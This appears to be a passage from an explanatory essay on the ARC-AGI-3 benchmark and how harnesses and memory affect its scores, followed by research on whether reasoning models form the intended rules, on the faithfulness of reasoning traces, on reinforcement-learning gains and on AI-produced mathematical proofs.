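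The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept back 110, half of them semi-private and half private. It deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, its designers looked at whether a single program less than half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games.

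The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels have more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero.

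Squaring the ratio makes the scores look low. A system that finished every level would score 25% if it took twice the human number of actions, and 11% if it took three times that number. So a score of 11% does not necessarily mean that a system failed most of the games. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. The next generation did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 had solved about 85% of ARC-AGI-2, so whatever it gained there helped little in these games, at least with the harness ARC Prize used.

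### How much of the score belongs to the harness

ARC Prize deliberately kept its harness minimal. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested those harnesses on other games. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with a clever harness mostly reflect the skill of the people who built it.

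In July 2026, OpenAI raised a different objection, that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of moves and short notes, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI used two settings from its own products to keep the reasoning and condense long histories. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

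This objection is good because the settings contain no advice about ARC games, and a person taking the test doesn't forget every plan after each move. ARC Prize accepted part of the objection and began to report two scores. One uses its standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses a "provider adapter" that preserves the reasoning and summarizes the history.

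ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both for the model OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, far more than it scored at the highest setting without the adapter. Memory therefore mattered more than effort. Effort still made a large difference when memory was poor, although the score at "none" was twice the score at "low", which ARC Prize does not explain. With the adapter, all the scores were so close to 100% that any benefit from extra reasoning would be hard to see.

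The adapter changes two things, and neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports their effects separately for the full set of games. The bottom row is a hint that the history matters a good deal, because a model with extended reasoning turned off presumably has little reasoning to preserve.

The new model and the better memory both contributed a lot to the rise in scores since July. On Hacker News, intenex complained that the scorecard showed Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness next to Astra's result with the adapter, although Sol would have scored an estimated 30% or so with OpenAI's harness. But the score rose sharply under either condition, from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from about 30% to 99.9% with memory preserved.

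The December results show the same pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. So the models' ranking depends partly on whether the test rewards deciding what to write down.

### What Astra's score supports

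ARC Prize had expected even AI systems that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The games were unpublished, so Astra had to infer the controls and the winning conditions during play, and it used too few actions to have done so by blind trial and error.

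This is the best evidence so far of skill acquisition by a commercial model. It is stronger than the ARC-AGI-2 scores because the hidden games differ more from the public games than ARC-AGI-2's hidden tasks do from its public tasks, and because the player has to find the evidence for a rule as well as infer the rule. The adapter does not weaken this evidence, since learning a game requires memory.

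Astra may still have trained on similar games. Its training data is not public, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper had warned that a developer could train a model on large numbers of synthetic lookalikes. A model trained this way would still have to identify each new game's rules, but it might be choosing among kinds of rule it already knew. The five months between GPT-5.5's release and Astra's would have left time for both such training and a general improvement in reasoning, and the scores cannot distinguish between the two.

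The foundation called Astra a "step-function change" and said it had met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, which was to build a working model of an unfamiliar environment and reach a goal without instructions. It did not call Astra AGI, and it noted that most of the world lacks the fixed rules and definite endings of the games.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found Astra "pretty impressive" and accepted that it was probably a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, because he had argued for years that AI needed symbolic models of the world. He withheld judgement on how robust the ability is, which he called the key question. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had got early access while sceptics had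 not.

He called all this very tentative. Forum users in gleem's thread *On Progress Toward AGI* also quote him as wanting to see Astra try the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours. ARC-AGI-3 is close to this task, but its games are tiny and turn-based.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. That shifts the dispute to invention, where Chollet and Marcus still have doubts. The test will need some way to decide whether an idea was new to the model.

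### Inference scaling and governance

Some writers on AI governance took o3 as a warning about rules based on training compute, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in early 2025 that if developers can increase capability by using more computation at the time of use, a training threshold misses part of what makes a system powerful. He added that the first very capable systems might then be too expensive for many people to run. Falling costs have weakened the second point more than the first. The price of an o3-level score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from about $4,500 per task to about $12 within a year, so high cost may delay wide use only briefly, though much of the drop came from running fewer attempts in parallel. A training threshold still doesn't account for how a system is run, and Astra's results suggest that this involves more than how much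 is spent. Astra scored higher and cost less with preserved memory, so a regulator who tested it only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated it.

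## Studies of rules, reasoning traces and failures

A correct grid does not show which rule the model used to produce it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, therefore asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer. They used ConceptARC, a public set of ARC-like puzzles with 480 test grids. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and its designers meant it to be easy for people.

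### Right answers from the wrong rules

The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the demonstrations but relies on something incidental, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them and take the second smallest. The answer was right, but the rule depends on which digits happen to stand for which colours.

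These results are for models with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python:

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The intended-rule figures for text combine the study's separate figures for correct and incorrect grids.

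People saw the puzzles as images and got 73% right. About 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, or 9% excluding rules the researchers couldn't classify. When o3 received the puzzles as text, 27% of its correct answers came with such a rule (21% unintended and 6% incorrect).

Accuracy on text inputs overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended abstraction. With only a few demonstrations, many patterns in the digits fit by chance, and some also give the right test answer. Claude was an exception, since it stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid.

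With images, accuracy understated how often each of the three models found the right rule. A model has to read the grid's size and every cell from the picture, and one misread cell makes the answer wrong even if the rule is right. Giving o3 access to Python raised its accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because it could then use computer-vision software.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people never saw the digits and so could not use numerical shortcuts. Nobody has tested what people would do if shown the digits. The models also may not have used the rules they stated. The stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could produce a matching rule without using it to find the answer.

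A smaller experiment tested how much models depend on the digits in ARC puzzles. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public puzzles with punctuation marks and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the usual format, as the coverage reading would predict. But the model kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score, and rows of punctuation may simply be harder for a language model to process.

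### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who has learned a rule can usually do more with it than apply it. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five other uses: writing the rule as a program, judging whether examples follow it, inventing an example, repairing a faulty example, and working back from an output to a possible input.

On public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the correct grid 63–89% of the time but passed all five further tests on 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1–8%.

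Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. A fairer comparison used 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Testing five different uses exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Most failures on those puzzles therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and only a small part comes from rules that the model can use in one way but not in another.

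The paper also reports that when a model had written a correct program but made a mistake in another test, the program agreed with the mistaken answer 21% of the time on the public puzzles. A low rate is expected, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, but the result does confirm that models sometimes state a rule correctly and then misapply it. The study has no human scores for the five uses, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

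*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) found similar unreliability using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It solved 83% of the grids that required finding the centre of something, but only 33% of those that required counting and 36% of those that required judging whether things were the same or different. A puzzle with a single test grid would hide many of these failures, whether they come from a partly correct rule or from slips in applying a correct one.

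The researchers also trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. With 24 examples, it got all ten grids right in 58% of the puzzles, far more than Qwen did with three. The small network could learn the rules, but it needed many more examples than ARC provides, so in Chollet's terms it acquired the skill inefficiently.

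Qwen's internal activity gives some evidence of abstraction. In its middle layers, puzzles that need the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar representations than puzzles that need different operations in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing only puzzles that looked alike barely lowered the figure, to 72%. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model relies on this structure to produce its answers. The structure would also be useful whether a model chooses among familiar operations or builds new rules, so it doesn't show which of these Qwen does.

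### Does the reasoning text explain the answer?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, rejects Chollet's account of o3, which treated a chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he proposes that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text a model writes before answering works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It changes the context the model answers from, which makes a good answer more likely, but it doesn't have to describe how the model reached that answer.

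Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that a model's intermediate text sometimes reads as sound reasoning. They think this may be an accident of training on human writing, so sensible-looking reasoning isn't a good reason for users to trust the answer that follows it.

The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from mazes. The researchers trained a 380-million-parameter model from scratch on each of three versions of a 500,000-maze dataset. In the first, each maze came with a correct path and a step-by-step record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The second had the same mazes and paths, but each record belonged to a different maze. The third left out the records. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, in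 the same three ways on 50,000 mazes.

| Training examples contained | Small model, familiar type of maze | Small model, unfamiliar type | Qwen3-8B, familiar type | Qwen3-8B, unfamiliar type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct search record | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Record from another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model trained on irrelevant records never wrote a valid record for the maze it was solving, yet it did about as well as the one trained on correct records. The meaning of the records therefore can't explain the large gain over training on paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the records' consistent format. Alternatively, the extra text may let the model do more useful computation, whatever the words are. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment at New York University in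 which strings of dots could replace a written chain of thought.

Valmeekam and colleagues say that the Qwen3-8B results broadly agree with those from the small model, but the table supports their conclusions less strongly. Irrelevant records did no better than paths alone, and correct records added 21 points on the unfamiliar mazes shown here. But on a cave-like type of maze, the version trained on paths alone did best, scoring 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct records and 38.1% for irrelevant ones. So the content of a trace can affect a pretrained model's performance, but correct content doesn't always help.

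This is even harder to apply to commercial models, which learn much of their reasoning by reinforcement learning on text they generate themselves. Quanta Magazine also reports a 2025 study of large open reasoning models in which 30–60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answer, while the rest had a larger effect.

Mitchell's position is more moderate than Kambhampati's. She told the magazine that reasoning training improves results, but that the reasoning text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be cut. She wants models to get the right answer for the right reason, because that would justify trusting them. For the ARC dispute, a sensible-looking trace is weak evidence that a model formed the rule it describes, and an unfaithful trace is also weak evidence that the model formed no rule.

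### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, looked for the point at which reasoning models break down. Their models are now well out of date. The main ones were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which the Apple researchers compared with counterparts that did not reason at length. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

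- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker jumping:** swap rows of red and blue checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

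On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero for both. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote less, though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

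One rebuttal is that the models ran out of tokens. Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. At five tokens per move, the answer alone would need about 164,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that accuracy had already dropped sharply beyond about eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or roughly 1,300 tokens, so the limit can't explain why accuracy began to drop there.

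Small errors could explain more of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete eight disks without a mistake 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never. Accuracy could therefore collapse without the model losing the rule at any particular size. Small errors would also explain why Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the algorithm didn't help, though not why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

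*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks instead of listing the moves. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they knew the procedure and that their difficulty was in carrying it out. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it rather than worked it out.

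The most damaging rebuttal concerns the river-crossing puzzles. For puzzles with more than three pairs, the Apple researchers used a boat that holds three people, which makes puzzles with six or more pairs impossible to solve. Models' failure on those puzzles is therefore not evidence about their reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the test with solvable versions, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages.

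There is less evidence about newer models on these exact puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it, but the article gives no test results. Kambhampati agrees that newer models can follow longer sequences of steps, and attributes this to more examples and better training signals. Astra's near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games also make it unlikely that the old limit still applies in the same form.

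### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, the gains of reasoning models are a form of elicitation. Researchers test this by comparing the trained model's pass@k scores with those of the base model it started from.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and the other three never:

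| | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 87% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 60 attempts. They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also found that the trained models' chains of reasoning were already among those the base models could produce, but that distillation, which trains a model on another model's output, could add new patterns of reasoning.

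This is good evidence that reinforcement learning often reweights what a model can already do. It is weaker evidence that the training destroys abilities, because 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the model never solves from one it solves once in 10,000 tries. Some of the base model's successes may also be lucky guesses, particularly when the answer is a single number.

The Apple study contains some contrary evidence. Given equal token budgets, models with and without long reasoning had similar pass@k scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. The reasoning models did better on a 2024 competition exam, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exam. They also did better on medium-sized puzzles. Perhaps harder problems reveal an ability that the base models lack. But the exam results are ambiguous, because models may have seen more of the older problems in training.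 Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, whereas models did worse.

Longer training may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers reported that a small model trained with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps solved some tasks that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

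These positions are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing skills and longer or better-ordered training builds new ones from them. A model that learns to do one step reliably can start to find solutions that need ten such steps, which its base model would almost never complete. But it gains this new skill in training before the test, so a reasoning model could still be using only abilities it already has when it attempts an ARC puzzle.

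### Proofs of open problems

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), an exposition for mathematicians, credits the proof to GPT-5.6. The theorem is that every network without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut part of the network off) has a list of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, the outlines of the four faces form such a list, because every edge borders two faces.

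*Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a letter by the mathematician Bill Tutte suggesting that the problem is at least 80 years old, rather than 50 as press reports said. GPT-5.6 therefore can't have retrieved the proof from its training data.

Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, explains that the proof starts from a known theorem by François Jaeger, who showed that one can label every link with a non-zero string of three bits so that the labels meeting at each point cancel out. The new proof uses linear algebra to turn these labels into a pair of colours for each link, with every colour appearing an even number of times at each point. The links of any one colour then split into closed loops, and since each link has two colours, the loops cover it twice.

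This looks like the recombination that Chollet attributed to o3, at a far higher level. Kambhampati could still call it approximate retrieval, arguing that the model combined familiar steps in a new order. But if retrieval includes finding a new combination that mathematicians missed for decades, the term no longer implies a lack of generalization, and it is hard to see what result would count against the theory.

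Earlier, in May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, another famous open problem in mathematics. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a person would, without proof-checking software. Outsiders can't fully check this, because OpenAI released only a summary of the reasoning, which two experts prepared with another OpenAI model.

These proofs are strong evidence that test-time compute can produce something new, and they make the broadest sceptical claims from 2025 hard to maintain. They bear less directly on ARC, because a conjecture comes with exact definitions and a model can draw on the vast amount of mathematics in its training data, while an ARC solver has to infer an unstated rule from a few examples. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover problem, but even with its memory preserved, it scored lower than OpenAI estimated for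 the average human tester on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which are small and unfamiliar to the player.
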